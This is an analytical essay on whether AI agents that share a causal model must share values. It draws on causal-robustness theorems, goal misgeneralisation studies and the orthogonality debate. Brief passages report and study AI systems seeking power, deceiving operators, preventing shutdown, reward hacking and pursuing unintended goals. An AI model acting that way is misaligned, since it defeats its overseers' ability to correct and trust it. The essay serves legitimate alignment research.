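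But these networks learned from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, and Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributed the convergence partly to the data. The experiments don't show whether an agent with different senses and a different history would also converge. They also didn't test whether the networks were robust or had causal models.

### What the proofs establish

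The 2024 theorem proves that optimal agents share concepts in a limited sense. Given one list of variables, their policies contain the same information about every cause that matters to both. Nayebi's corollary and natural latents add stronger kinds of agreement under extra conditions that robustness doesn't guarantee. None of these results shows that two robust agents must divide the world into the same variables, which is probably what most people mean by having the same concepts.

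The theorems require that the agent be told about each shift, which helps a little in deciding whether an AI system shares concepts with the people it deals with. If people describe the shifts in their own terms and the system still chooses well after all of them, its policy must encode a causal model in those terms, whatever variables it uses internally. It could then at least act correctly on what people told it about infections and inflammation, whereas a system robust only to shifts in its own variables might not.

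## Deciding whether a shared causal model fixes preferences

The theorems don't support the last step of the argument for shared values, which is that two agents with the same causal model, including the same variables, arrows and probabilities, should want the same things. The theorems take the agent's utility function as an input, and they hold for almost any utility function that makes the best decision depend on the environment. To make "almost any" precise, Richens and Everitt describe each task by a list of numbers between 0 and 1, some of them probabilities and some utilities, and note that one can choose each number independently of the others. For example, the probability that an infection leads to inflammation doesn't limit how much an agent minds either condition.

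The theorems assume that an agent's preferences are independent of its causal model, so they can't prove it. Someone who thinks that understanding the world changes what a mind wants could object that the framework leaves this effect out. The framework can show only that opposite preferences are consistent with the same causal model and the same degree of robustness.

### One causal model, any utility function

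Richens and Everitt's first two theorems go from good decisions to a causal model. Their third goes the other way.

**Theorem 3.** Suppose a causal model M = (G, P) includes every common cause of its variables. Then M determines an optimal policy after any intervention, for any utility function whose direct causes in the environment are among those variables. If each probability in M is wrong by at most a small ε, M determines policies whose regret grows linearly in ε.

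In the proof, an agent uses the model to calculate the probability of each outcome after the intervention, works out the expected utility of each decision, and chooses the decision with the highest. For example, suppose somebody has cleared the inflammation from every patient in the hospital ward, and half the patients still have an infection. For the painkiller doctor, the expected gain from treating is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.30, so not treating is better. For the antibiotic doctor, the expected gain is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, so treating is better. The two calculations use the same probabilities and differ only in the utilities.

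Small errors in the model have limited effects. If the model's probability of inflammation among infected patients is 0.70 instead of 0.75, its estimate of the painkiller's gain on a fully infected ward is too low by 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. A doctor who mixed that ward with one where every patient's condition was known would choose wrongly only if the two decisions were within 0.04 of each other in value.

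Theorem 3 also covers interventions that aren't local, such as causing inflammation in exactly those patients who have an infection. But the new utility function can't depend on variables outside the model, so even a perfect model of infections wouldn't help someone whose utility depends only on the tides.

Richens and Everitt suggest, based on Theorem 3, that a system trained for a narrow purpose could use its causal model for other tasks. If it can, the model is as available for bad aims as for good ones.

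### A doctor with the opposite aim

The next calculation is not from Richens and Everitt's paper, and it covers only agents that choose between two decisions. Suppose another doctor's utility function is the negative of the painkiller doctor's. This reversed doctor gains 0.4 from treating a patient with neither condition and 0.2 from treating one with only an infection, but loses 0.2 from treating one with only inflammation and 0.6 from treating one with both.

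The observer starts with do(X = 0), as before. The painkiller doctor's expected gain from treating was −0.25, so the reversed doctor's is 0.25, and the reversed doctor treats. In a mixture with do(X = 1, Y = 1), the reversed doctor is indifferent when

$$q \times 0.25 - (1-q) \times 0.6 = 0,$$

which gives q = 12/17, the same flip point as for the painkiller doctor. Multiplying every gain by −1 changes which decision is better, but it doesn't change where the two are equal. All four of the flips that revealed the causal model therefore stay where they were.

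| First shift (weight q) | Second shift (weight 1 − q) | Painkiller doctor, as q rises | Reversed doctor, as q rises | Flip at q = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | do(X = 1, Y = 1) | Stops treating | Starts treating | 12/17 |
| do(X = 1) | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | Starts treating | Stops treating | 1/2 |
| do(Y = 0) | do(X = 1, Y = 1) | Stops treating | Starts treating | 2/3 |
| do(Y = 1) | do(X = 0, Y = 0) | Starts treating | Stops treating | 1/2 |

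An observer who knows the reversed doctor's utilities solves 0.4 − 0.6p = 0.25 and finds that the chance of inflammation is 0.25, as before. The other three flips give the same probabilities as before too, so the observer recovers the same arrow from infection to inflammation. If both doctors may make mistakes with a regret of up to 0.06, each could switch anywhere between 0.635 and 0.776 in the first mixture, and the observer would miss the same arrows in both cases.

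As before, the observer can find out what each doctor wants by mixing wards where both variables are fixed. Mixing do(X = 0, Y = 0) with do(X = 1, Y = 1) flips both doctors' decisions at q = 0.6, so the gain from treating someone with neither condition is minus two thirds of the gain from treating someone with both conditions. Mixing do(X = 1, Y = 0) with do(X = 1, Y = 1) gives a flip at q = 0.75, so the gain from treating someone with infection alone is minus one third of the gain with both conditions. Mixing do(X = 0, Y = 0) with do(X = 0, Y = 1) gives a flip at q = 1/3, so the gain from treating someone with inflammation alone is one third of the gain with both conditions.

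These ratios are the same for the two doctors. The observer only has to see what each does when every patient has both conditions to tell them apart. The painkiller doctor treats, so the four gains, in the order neither, inflammation only, infection only and both, are in the proportions −2, 1, −1 and 3. The reversed doctor doesn't treat, so the proportions are 2, −1, 1 and −3. The same kind of questioning therefore shows both that the doctors have the same causal model and that they want opposite things.

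This case is a counterexample to the claim that a shared causal model fixes preferences, as long as both doctors choose optimally and believe the observer. It would not be one if the model also contained a fact that by itself would motivate any agent who knew it.

### Preferences that the choices don't show

When there are more than two decisions, reversing the utilities can greatly change how much an agent needs to know. Suppose the hospital also stocks a poison that makes every patient worse off by 1. The painkiller doctor never uses it and still needs the causal model to decide when to give painkillers. The reversed doctor should give the poison whatever has happened on the ward, and so doesn't need to know anything about infection or inflammation. The reversed task therefore fails domain dependence, even though the original task satisfies it.

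The doctors' choices also reveal less than their full preferences. Two doctors could gain the same as each other from treating each kind of patient, even though one regrets that infections exist and the other enjoys them. Neither doctor's decision affects how many infections there are, so they would make the same choices on every ward and reveal the same causal model. Their difference in attitude could matter a great deal if they had a new option, such as closing the contaminated well.

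In an unmediated task, an agent's choices show only how much better one decision is than another in each situation, so even complete agreement in behaviour wouldn't show that two agents shared all their values.

### Agents that take any goal

We can't infer an agent's preferences from the 2025 theorem about many goals either, but for a different reason. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a map from its history and a goal to an action, so somebody else supplies the goal. The robot at the sticky door has to be equally good at making the door open at most three times and at making it open more than three times, so it can't satisfy the definition by caring about only one of these outcomes.

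The definition also counts a refusal as a failure. A robot that understood the building perfectly but refused to lock people in their rooms would have a failure rate of 1 at that goal. The proof uses only a small set of goals, so an observer could still recover much of the robot's transition model from harmless ones. The theorem is therefore compatible with the robot having values, but doesn't imply that it has any.

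Richens and colleagues compare three ways of inferring a goal, a policy or a model of the environment from the other two. Planning derives the policy from the goal and the model, inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from the policy and the model, and their own theorem derives the model from the policy and the goal. If the model fixed the goal, inverse reinforcement learning wouldn't need the policy. A single policy isn't enough either, because only optimal behaviour in several environments can fully determine an agent's reward. The observer could recover the two doctors' gains because the mixed wards provided many environments.

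### Means that suit many ends

Knowledge might still indirectly affect what agents want, because many different aims require the same means. The painkiller doctor and the reversed doctor would both want to get accurate test results, have access to the drug cabinet and keep their jobs. As Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an AI system with the wrong goal may similarly seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down, because doing so would help it achieve that goal.

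Two robust agents that know the same causes may well recognise the same means as useful. This is a form of convergence, but it doesn't make their aims more compatible. The two doctors would both want the key to the drug cabinet, and each would have good reason to keep it from the other.

Knowledge can also remove a desire that rests on a false belief without changing the end that the desire served. A sailor who thinks a barometer's needle causes the weather might want to hold the needle at "high" to keep the weather calm. After learning that the weather moves the needle, the sailor would lose this desire but still want calm weather.

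Some ultimate goals presuppose something false. Suppose a sailor's deepest wish is to please a storm god that doesn't exist. That wish can't be a utility function over the variables in a correct causal model, so a sailor who learned the truth would have to change or abandon it. But the facts don't determine what should replace it. One sailor might decide that safe voyages were what really mattered, while another might keep up the rituals for their own sake.

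### When skill survives and the goal doesn't

The training that makes a system robust might also shape its goals. If so, robust systems could end up with similar preferences even though their causal models don't require it. The main evidence concerns **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation.

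Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in simple video games. In one, an agent got a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. In another game, an agent got a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When it was put in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agent had apparently come to pursue keys for their own sake, because collecting them had helped it open chests in training.

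Langosco and colleagues say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to the reward function. This is close to the division between a causal model and a utility function. Their experiments suggest that an agent's capabilities can carry over to a new environment when its goals don't.

The coin experiment is better evidence about the agents' behaviour than about their preferences. An agent that runs past a coin might have learned to go right, or might not recognise a coin in an unfamiliar place. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) concludes that nobody can yet show conclusively that such systems have learned a different goal, and adds that failures of goals and of capabilities are often hard to tell apart.

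Improving an agent's world model may not correct its goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a transition model and a separate reward model. Improving the transition model would probably reduce incompetent behaviour. But if the reward model were systematically biased, this could make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

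### Whether robust training fixes the goal

A stronger argument for shared values is that training for robustness may force an agent to adopt the intended goal. The 2024 theorem measures regret by a particular utility function. If that function rewards reaching the coin, an agent that ran past the coin would have high regret whenever somebody moved it, so it wouldn't count as robust at that task.

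Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a result of this kind in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their example, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, and the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner does well unless the cheese is somewhere else. Ordinary training tries to maximise average reward over a fixed range of mazes, but in practice it stops slightly short of the maximum. If the allowed shortfall is 1% of the greatest possible reward, and at most 1% of the training mazes have the cheese elsewhere, a mouse that always goes to the corner can stay within that limit. The same mouse could then miss nearly all the reward if the cheese were always elsewhere.

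**Minimax regret** training is instead designed to minimize the agent's greatest regret. An adversary looks for mazes where the agent does badly, so a mouse that ignored the cheese would get more and more mazes with cheese away from the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's greatest regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its expected reward is also within ε of the best possible for any distribution over the mazes in the set. This assumes that the policy receives the details of the maze, much as the doctor hears about each shift. Conversely, any policy robust to every such distribution must be a minimax regret policy.

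Their experiments with three maze games partly support this. Ordinary training produced goal misgeneralisation in two of them unless about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one. In the third, about 1% was enough. Training with the best adversary, which could calculate regret exactly, avoided the problem in all three games even when only one maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals. But training with an adversary that had to estimate regret from the agent's past scores did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

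So robust training can fix an agent's goal, at least as far as its behaviour shows, but that goal is whatever the trainer rewards. The proof assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual mazes. A trainer who rewarded reaching the corner instead of the cheese could use the same method to produce a mouse that robustly seeks corners. Both mice would have to learn how to get through the same mazes, but they would have the same goal only if their trainers had the same goal for them.

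### The same mazes, different preferences

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes close to testing this directly. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes of the same kind but rewarded them for reaching different objects, such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve agents had one goal each, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first in 100 attempts.

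The training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences between unfamiliar pairs of objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, so that a larger difference in scores meant a more reliable choice. For about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

The agents' preferences depended on their training histories. A preference from the first stage could persist through the second, even for a colour or shape that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing their order could significantly change the agent's final preferences. Two agents could therefore train on the same goals in the same kind of maze, but in opposite orders, and end up with different preferences.

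The network's own tendencies also affected which new objects the agents pursued, and shape generally had more influence than colour. But in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. An agent could have either preference without being mistaken about how to get through a maze.

Brown and Young's results are hard to reconcile with the idea that learning the same world is enough to produce the same values. Which goals training favours, if it favours any, seems to depend on the order of the tasks and the design of the network as well as on the environment. However, Brown and Young did not test whether their agents had learned the same transition model, and mazes with coloured shapes are very different from the environments that people care about.

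### Predicting choices in a new setting

If a causal model doesn't fix an agent's preferences, observers might still infer them from its past behaviour and then predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) examine how far this can work. They assume that an AI system acts on some causal model, chooses what it believes is best, and is **grounded**, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed.

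In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Good blood pressure occurs naturally in 40% of patients. All of these patients recover on treatment 1, and half recover on treatment 0. A hospital now wants to use the AI for people who take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. Observers know that treatment 1's advantage among the original 40% adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the overall recovery rate. But they don't know what the AI believes would happen to the other 60% once the drug had changed their blood pressure. It could believe that all of them would recover on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0, or the reverse. The AI may believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so observers can't predict its choice.

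They could if the change affected fewer people. Suppose 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, and 80% of them recovered on treatment 1 and 30% on treatment 0. Treatment 1's advantage would then be at least 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.35, whatever the AI believed about the remaining 10%. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for ruling out a decision in this way. If the AI learns that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, its past behaviour never rules out any decision.

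Past behaviour also can't show whether the AI thinks its decisions are fair, if a fair decision is one that would have served the same patient equally well had they belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that observed behaviour is always consistent with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this counterfactual sense.

These limits hold even when observers know exactly what the AI is trying to achieve. Bellot and colleagues then suppose that the AI has learned a slightly different goal, such as its own idea of health instead of the measured recovery. If at least 90% of patients who recover by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's measure, observers can still narrow down its preferences somewhat. The AI may believe that treatment 1's advantage is anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If observers can't assume any link between the two measures, the range is from −1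 to 1, and they can't learn anything from the AI's record about what it will choose.

A guarantee that the AI had the correct causal model would remove the uncertainty about its beliefs. In the world that Bellot and colleagues describe, 80% of patients on the second drug would recover with treatment 1 and 20% with treatment 0. An AI that knew this would choose treatment 1 if it wanted patients to recover and treatment 0 if it wanted the opposite.

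## Whether a causal model could contain moral facts that motivate

The example of the reversed doctor shows that a shared causal model does not determine preferences, unless the model contains some fact that would motivate anyone who knew it. Moral facts are the obvious candidates. If it is true that needless cruelty is wrong, and nobody can grasp this without caring about it, then any two minds that understood the world well enough would share at least some aims.

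The orthogonality thesis is the best-known statement of the opposite view. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach or making as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system can't have very complex goals, and a clever agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so it doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely.

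Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, examines an argument against the thesis from earlier work by the mathematician Olle Häggström. It has three premises: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (motivational internalism). Its conclusion is that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly everything, would learn the moral truths and want to act on them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. The share who favored both could be from about 7% to 41%, and Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism.

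The theorems could support the second premise if moral facts are among the causes that robust agents must learn. Whether knowing moral facts would motivate an agent is a separate question.

### Whether wrongness causes anything

Suppose you turn a corner, see some young people pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and see at once that this is wrong. Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, asks what explains your judgement, and compares it with that of a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks a proton has gone by. The best explanation of the physicist's thought includes a real proton that made the trail. Explaining your judgement seems to require only the fire, the cat and your moral outlook. Even if the young people did it "because it is wrong", their belief that it was wrong moved them, rather than the wrongness itself.

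In a causal graph, this would mean that arrows run to your judgement from the fire and your upbringing, but not from wrongness. To test this directly, an experimenter would have to make the act no longer wrong while leaving everything else unchanged, including the fire and the cat's pain. That seems impossible, because most philosophers on both sides accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way.

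Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman in 1985 by proposing a different test, asking what would have happened if the act had not been wrong. The young people would have to have been doing something else, such as washing the cat, and you wouldn't have judged it wrong. Sturgeon argued similarly that if Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would not have done what he did, and we would not believe that he was depraved. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Sturgeon's examples need not be judgements made on the spot, because it is enough if moral facts help to explain any moral belief or any observation. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) includes his example of Midshipman Woodworth, a naval officer who bungled the rescue of snowbound settlers in 1847. A historian attributed the failure to Woodworth's bad character, which is a moral explanation of an ordinary event.

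Sturgeon's test may be too easy to pass. If the barometer needle hadn't been low this morning, there would probably have been no storm, because the needle usually tracks the weather. The needle therefore passes the test as an explanation of the storm, even though jamming it would not have changed the weather. Wrongness could likewise be a by-product of cruelty that accompanies our judgements without affecting them. *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys the limits of such tests but argues that some explanations require moral properties.

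### If goodness is a natural property

Naturalist realists avoid the by-product objection by holding that moral properties are part of the natural world. If wrongness is something like the deliberate infliction of pointless suffering, then wrongness causes whatever that suffering causes. Richard Boyd proposed in the 1980s that goodness is a cluster of things that meet important human needs, such as friendship and control over one's own life, together with the social arrangements that help them sustain one another. Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want it. He tied moral rightness to what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally, and argued that societies that neglect a group's interests risk unrest. On both accounts, people can learn about goodness from its effects.

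Suppose the harbour employs dockers, and fair treatment lowers the chance of a strike in a given month from 50% to 10%. A merchant decides each month whether to send goods through the port, and loses money if there is a strike. Fairness is therefore a causal ancestor of the merchant's utility. The merchant must know both percentages to choose well after somebody changes how the port treats its dockers. A speculator who profits from strikes must know them too. A sailor who cares only about storms can be perfectly robust without knowing anything about fairness. On the naturalist view, the theorems therefore require an agent to track a moral property only if it affects something the agent already cares about.

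Even the merchant may not need fairness as a separate variable. If the variables include wages, hours and accident pay, and these fully determine whether the treatment is fair, the merchant can predict strikes from them directly. Somebody with the right moral theory could work out from the merchant's model whether the dockers' treatment was fair, but the merchant might never have thought about it. Boyd's view still gives an agent with limited memory a reason to form the concept, because things that reliably occur together are easier to store as one.

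### If moral facts cause nothing

Non-naturalist realists, such as G. E. Moore and Derek Parfit, hold that moral facts are of a different kind from the facts that science studies. On most versions of this view, moral facts have no effects, so they can't be ancestors of anyone's utility. Theorem 1 then gives no reason to expect a robust agent to learn them. Majors thinks non-naturalists should stay open to the possibility that moral properties are causes. If they are, the merchant's case would apply to non-natural moral facts too.

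A fact can exist without causing anything, so this doesn't refute non-naturalism. *Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* (2000) challenges Harman's demand that we accept moral facts only if they help explain observations. Harman himself says this requirement would be too strong if applied to every hypothesis. Hypotheses about the average American never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we can still have evidence for them.

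Mathematics offers non-naturalists a better model. Nobody can intervene on the fact that 5 + 7 = 12, but every capable agent needs arithmetic. Perhaps a superintelligence would similarly discover moral truths by reasoning. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, counts this as one way AI might come to share our values. But Harman argues that mathematics differs from ethics because scientists use mathematics to explain what they observe and never seem to need purely moral assumptions. Similarly, an agent in the theorems needs arithmetic to calculate expected utility whatever its goals, but it needs a moral premise only if its utility function already refers to morality.

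### Knowing what people call good

People's moral beliefs have effects, whether or not moral facts do. They influence what people buy, whom they vote for and when they go on strike, so an agent whose utility depends on people's behaviour may have to predict those beliefs accurately, which it can do without sharing them.

Suppose an AI system decides whether to cancel a ferry in bad weather. It correctly estimates a 90% probability that people would call the outcome good if it cancels, and 20% if it sails. Sailing also brings in fares, which add 0.5 to the system's utility. Let G be 1 if people would call the outcome good and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight that the system's utility function gives to G. The expected utilities are 0.9w for cancelling and 0.2w + 0.5 for sailing.

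| Weight on G | Cancel | Sail | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | Cancel |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | Sail |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | Sail |
| −1 | −0.90 | 0.30 | Sail |

The system's estimates are equally accurate in every row, but it cancels only if w is above about 0.71. A preference for what people call good can therefore be too weak to change the decision. A system with w = 0 might still need to predict G if angry passengers later bought fewer tickets.

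### Whether a moral judgement brings a motive

An internalist could object that predicting what people call good is different from judging that something is good. Externalists hold that even a sincere moral judgement can leave a person unmoved. Their usual example is the amoralist, who can explain expertly why lying is wrong but has no inclination to stop lying. Strong internalists reply that amoralists don't really make moral judgements, because they either use the words without fully meaning them or lack the concepts.

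Dung points out that this reply makes internalism much less useful as a guarantee of good behaviour. If a superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, strong internalism would imply only that it had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, even if it had written excellent ethics papers beforehand.

For the same reason, a defender of convergence can't simply add internalism to the theorems. If moral knowledge is the kind of information a causal model contains, an agent can use it for any purpose, as the ferry system does. If it also includes a motive, having an accurate causal model doesn't show that an agent has moral knowledge. In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Shang Lu (2026) similarly treats working out moral principles and intending to act on them as separate capacities, and holds that an AI system would need both, plus the ability to revise its principles,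 to have an ethics of its own.

Many internalists hold only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a robust agent may be neither. Bostrom borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be superb at planning, which is all that low regret requires.

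Bostrom also gives three ways the orthogonality thesis could survive even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. The agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, as when the ferry system gives G a weight of 0.5. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring such beliefs, like the sailor who knows nothing about fairness. Or it might work so differently from us that it has nothing we could call beliefs or desires. The doctor with the rule book is a simple example, since a book can guide good decisions without having beliefs.

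### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. The theorems' framework suits this view because it represents probabilities and utilities separately. An opponent of Hume might say that some desires just are beliefs. On the **desire-as-belief thesis**, a rational agent wants something exactly as much as it believes that thing to be good. *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit, 2004) discusses David Lewis's 1988 proof that this thesis conflicts with decision theory.

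Let A be the claim that a sailor will put to sea today, and A° the claim that putting to sea today would be good. To keep things simple, putting to sea has a value of 1 if it is good and 0 otherwise. The thesis then requires

$$V(A) = P(A^\circ),$$

where V(A) is how much the sailor wants to put to sea. Suppose the sailor gives each claim a probability of one half and thinks they are independent. All four combinations of true and false then have a probability of one quarter. A reliable friend now says that at least one of the claims is true. This leaves three equally likely combinations, and A° is true in two of them, so P(A°) rises to 2/3.

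In the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) is how good the sailor expects things to be, supposing A is true. The friend's news leaves V(A) at 1/2, because if the sailor puts to sea, at least one of the claims is true anyway. The news has changed the belief but not the desire, so the thesis can't hold both before and after the news.

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that a rational person wants something to the extent of its expected goodness, not the probability that it is good. The expected goodness of putting to sea, supposing the sailor does so, is 1/2 both before and after the news. Broome argues that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept this version. If he is right, Lewis's proof rules out one way of linking desires to beliefs about goodness but doesn't show that Hume was right.

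Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, argue that Hume's opponents can also escape by adopting a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would bring about. If putting to sea has no effect on whether doing so is good, the probability of A° under do(A) is still 2/3 after the news, so the desire rises along with the belief. This is especially relevant here because Richens and Everitt also evaluate a policy by its expected utility under an intervention that sets the decision.

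Hájek and Pettit suggest another way to avoid the proof's conclusion. If what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, A° may be a different claim after the news than it was before, and the proof fails. This would preserve the link between belief and desire but wouldn't help the case for shared values, since two agents in different states of mind could both be right about what is good and still want different things.

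These replies allow for agents that want whatever they believe to be good. They don't show that every capable agent must be like that.

### Whether a more intelligent mind would change its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which finds the means to a given goal. But an AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, like ours but greater, and people can reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that this was a poor way to spend a life. It would be strange if a mind that surpassed us at everything else could not do the same.

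Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that such a mind could reflect, but asks what standard it would use. An AI that wants only paperclips will judge a change of goal by how many paperclips would result, and will usually find that keeping its goal produces more. It might know that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering, without caring about that balance. If it switched to protecting ecosystems because that was a worthier goal, its original goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find a better goal". He leaves open whether moral realism could undermine this reasoning.

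Häggström's reply is convincing for an agent that judges everything by one fixed goal, including whether to change that goal. The theorems describe agents in much the same way. But people often don't know exactly what they want, and it is unclear whether advanced AI systems will have a single, clearly defined goal. Reflection might greatly change what agents without such a goal want, though this alone doesn't imply that they would all come to want the same things.

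Railton made a more cautious case in a 2020 paper that Dung quotes. He suggests, partly from evidence about cognitive deficits in psychopaths, that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other. If so, an immoral superintelligence would be possible but hard to build. Dung answers that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, can make systems very good at pursuing almost any reward. Some have learned to steer in endless circles in a video game because this collected points. Dung admits that nobody knows whether the same is true for the full range of abilities a superintelligence would need. That seems to be the most important gap in the case for orthogonality as a practical forecast.

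*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to separating knowledge from values. It argues that the two evolved together in living things because both served survival and growth, so a mind with superb knowledge and arbitrary values is unrealistic. This is a good reason to expect patterns in what evolved creatures want. But cats and mice both evolved this way, and they still have opposite interests in whether the mouse escapes.

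Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that no theory of morality makes it likely that people with superintelligent advisers would come to agree on what is good and act on it. If externalism is true, people could learn the moral truth and ignore it. If internalism is true, people who expected a moral belief to change their motives might avoid acquiring it. Theorem 1 would rule out such avoidance only for moral properties that affected a robust agent's utility, since ignorance of those would cause regret. If there are no objective moral truths, people who reflect from different starting points have little reason to reach the same answer. Even two people who both wanted to maximise happiness might disagree about which experiences were best.

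Sekatskaya takes convergence through moral truth seriously, but thinks it would fail if people controlled AI systems by force, because the systems would not willingly keep norms that people had used to suppress them. If resentment or self-interest can override moral knowledge in this way, that knowledge doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

### The premise that convergence needs

A defender of value convergence must therefore add the premise that learning the moral facts gives any sufficiently capable agent a motive to act on them that is strong enough to override its other aims. Without this premise, the reversed doctor could know every moral truth and go on harming patients. The defender must also assume that moral facts exist and that capable agents learn them.

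A weaker premise might be enough for AI systems that people design. *A testable approach to AI value alignment* imagines a superintelligence that arrives in the 1800s, adopts the values of the time and permits slavery. The paper argues that if a goal describes a property that can be discovered, inquiry could correct such mistakes and bring different agents' values together. For this to happen, the agents must want what is good, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought contrasts such agents with someone who wants to help the poor and believes that doing so is best, but wouldn't change course if they learned that something else was better.

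If two agents both wanted whatever was good, and goodness were a natural property, goodness would be a direct cause of both their utilities. The theorems would then imply that, if both agents were robust and described the world with the same variables, they would have to learn the same causes of goodness, except any they could miss given their level of regret. But they would both want what was good only because somebody had given them that aim.
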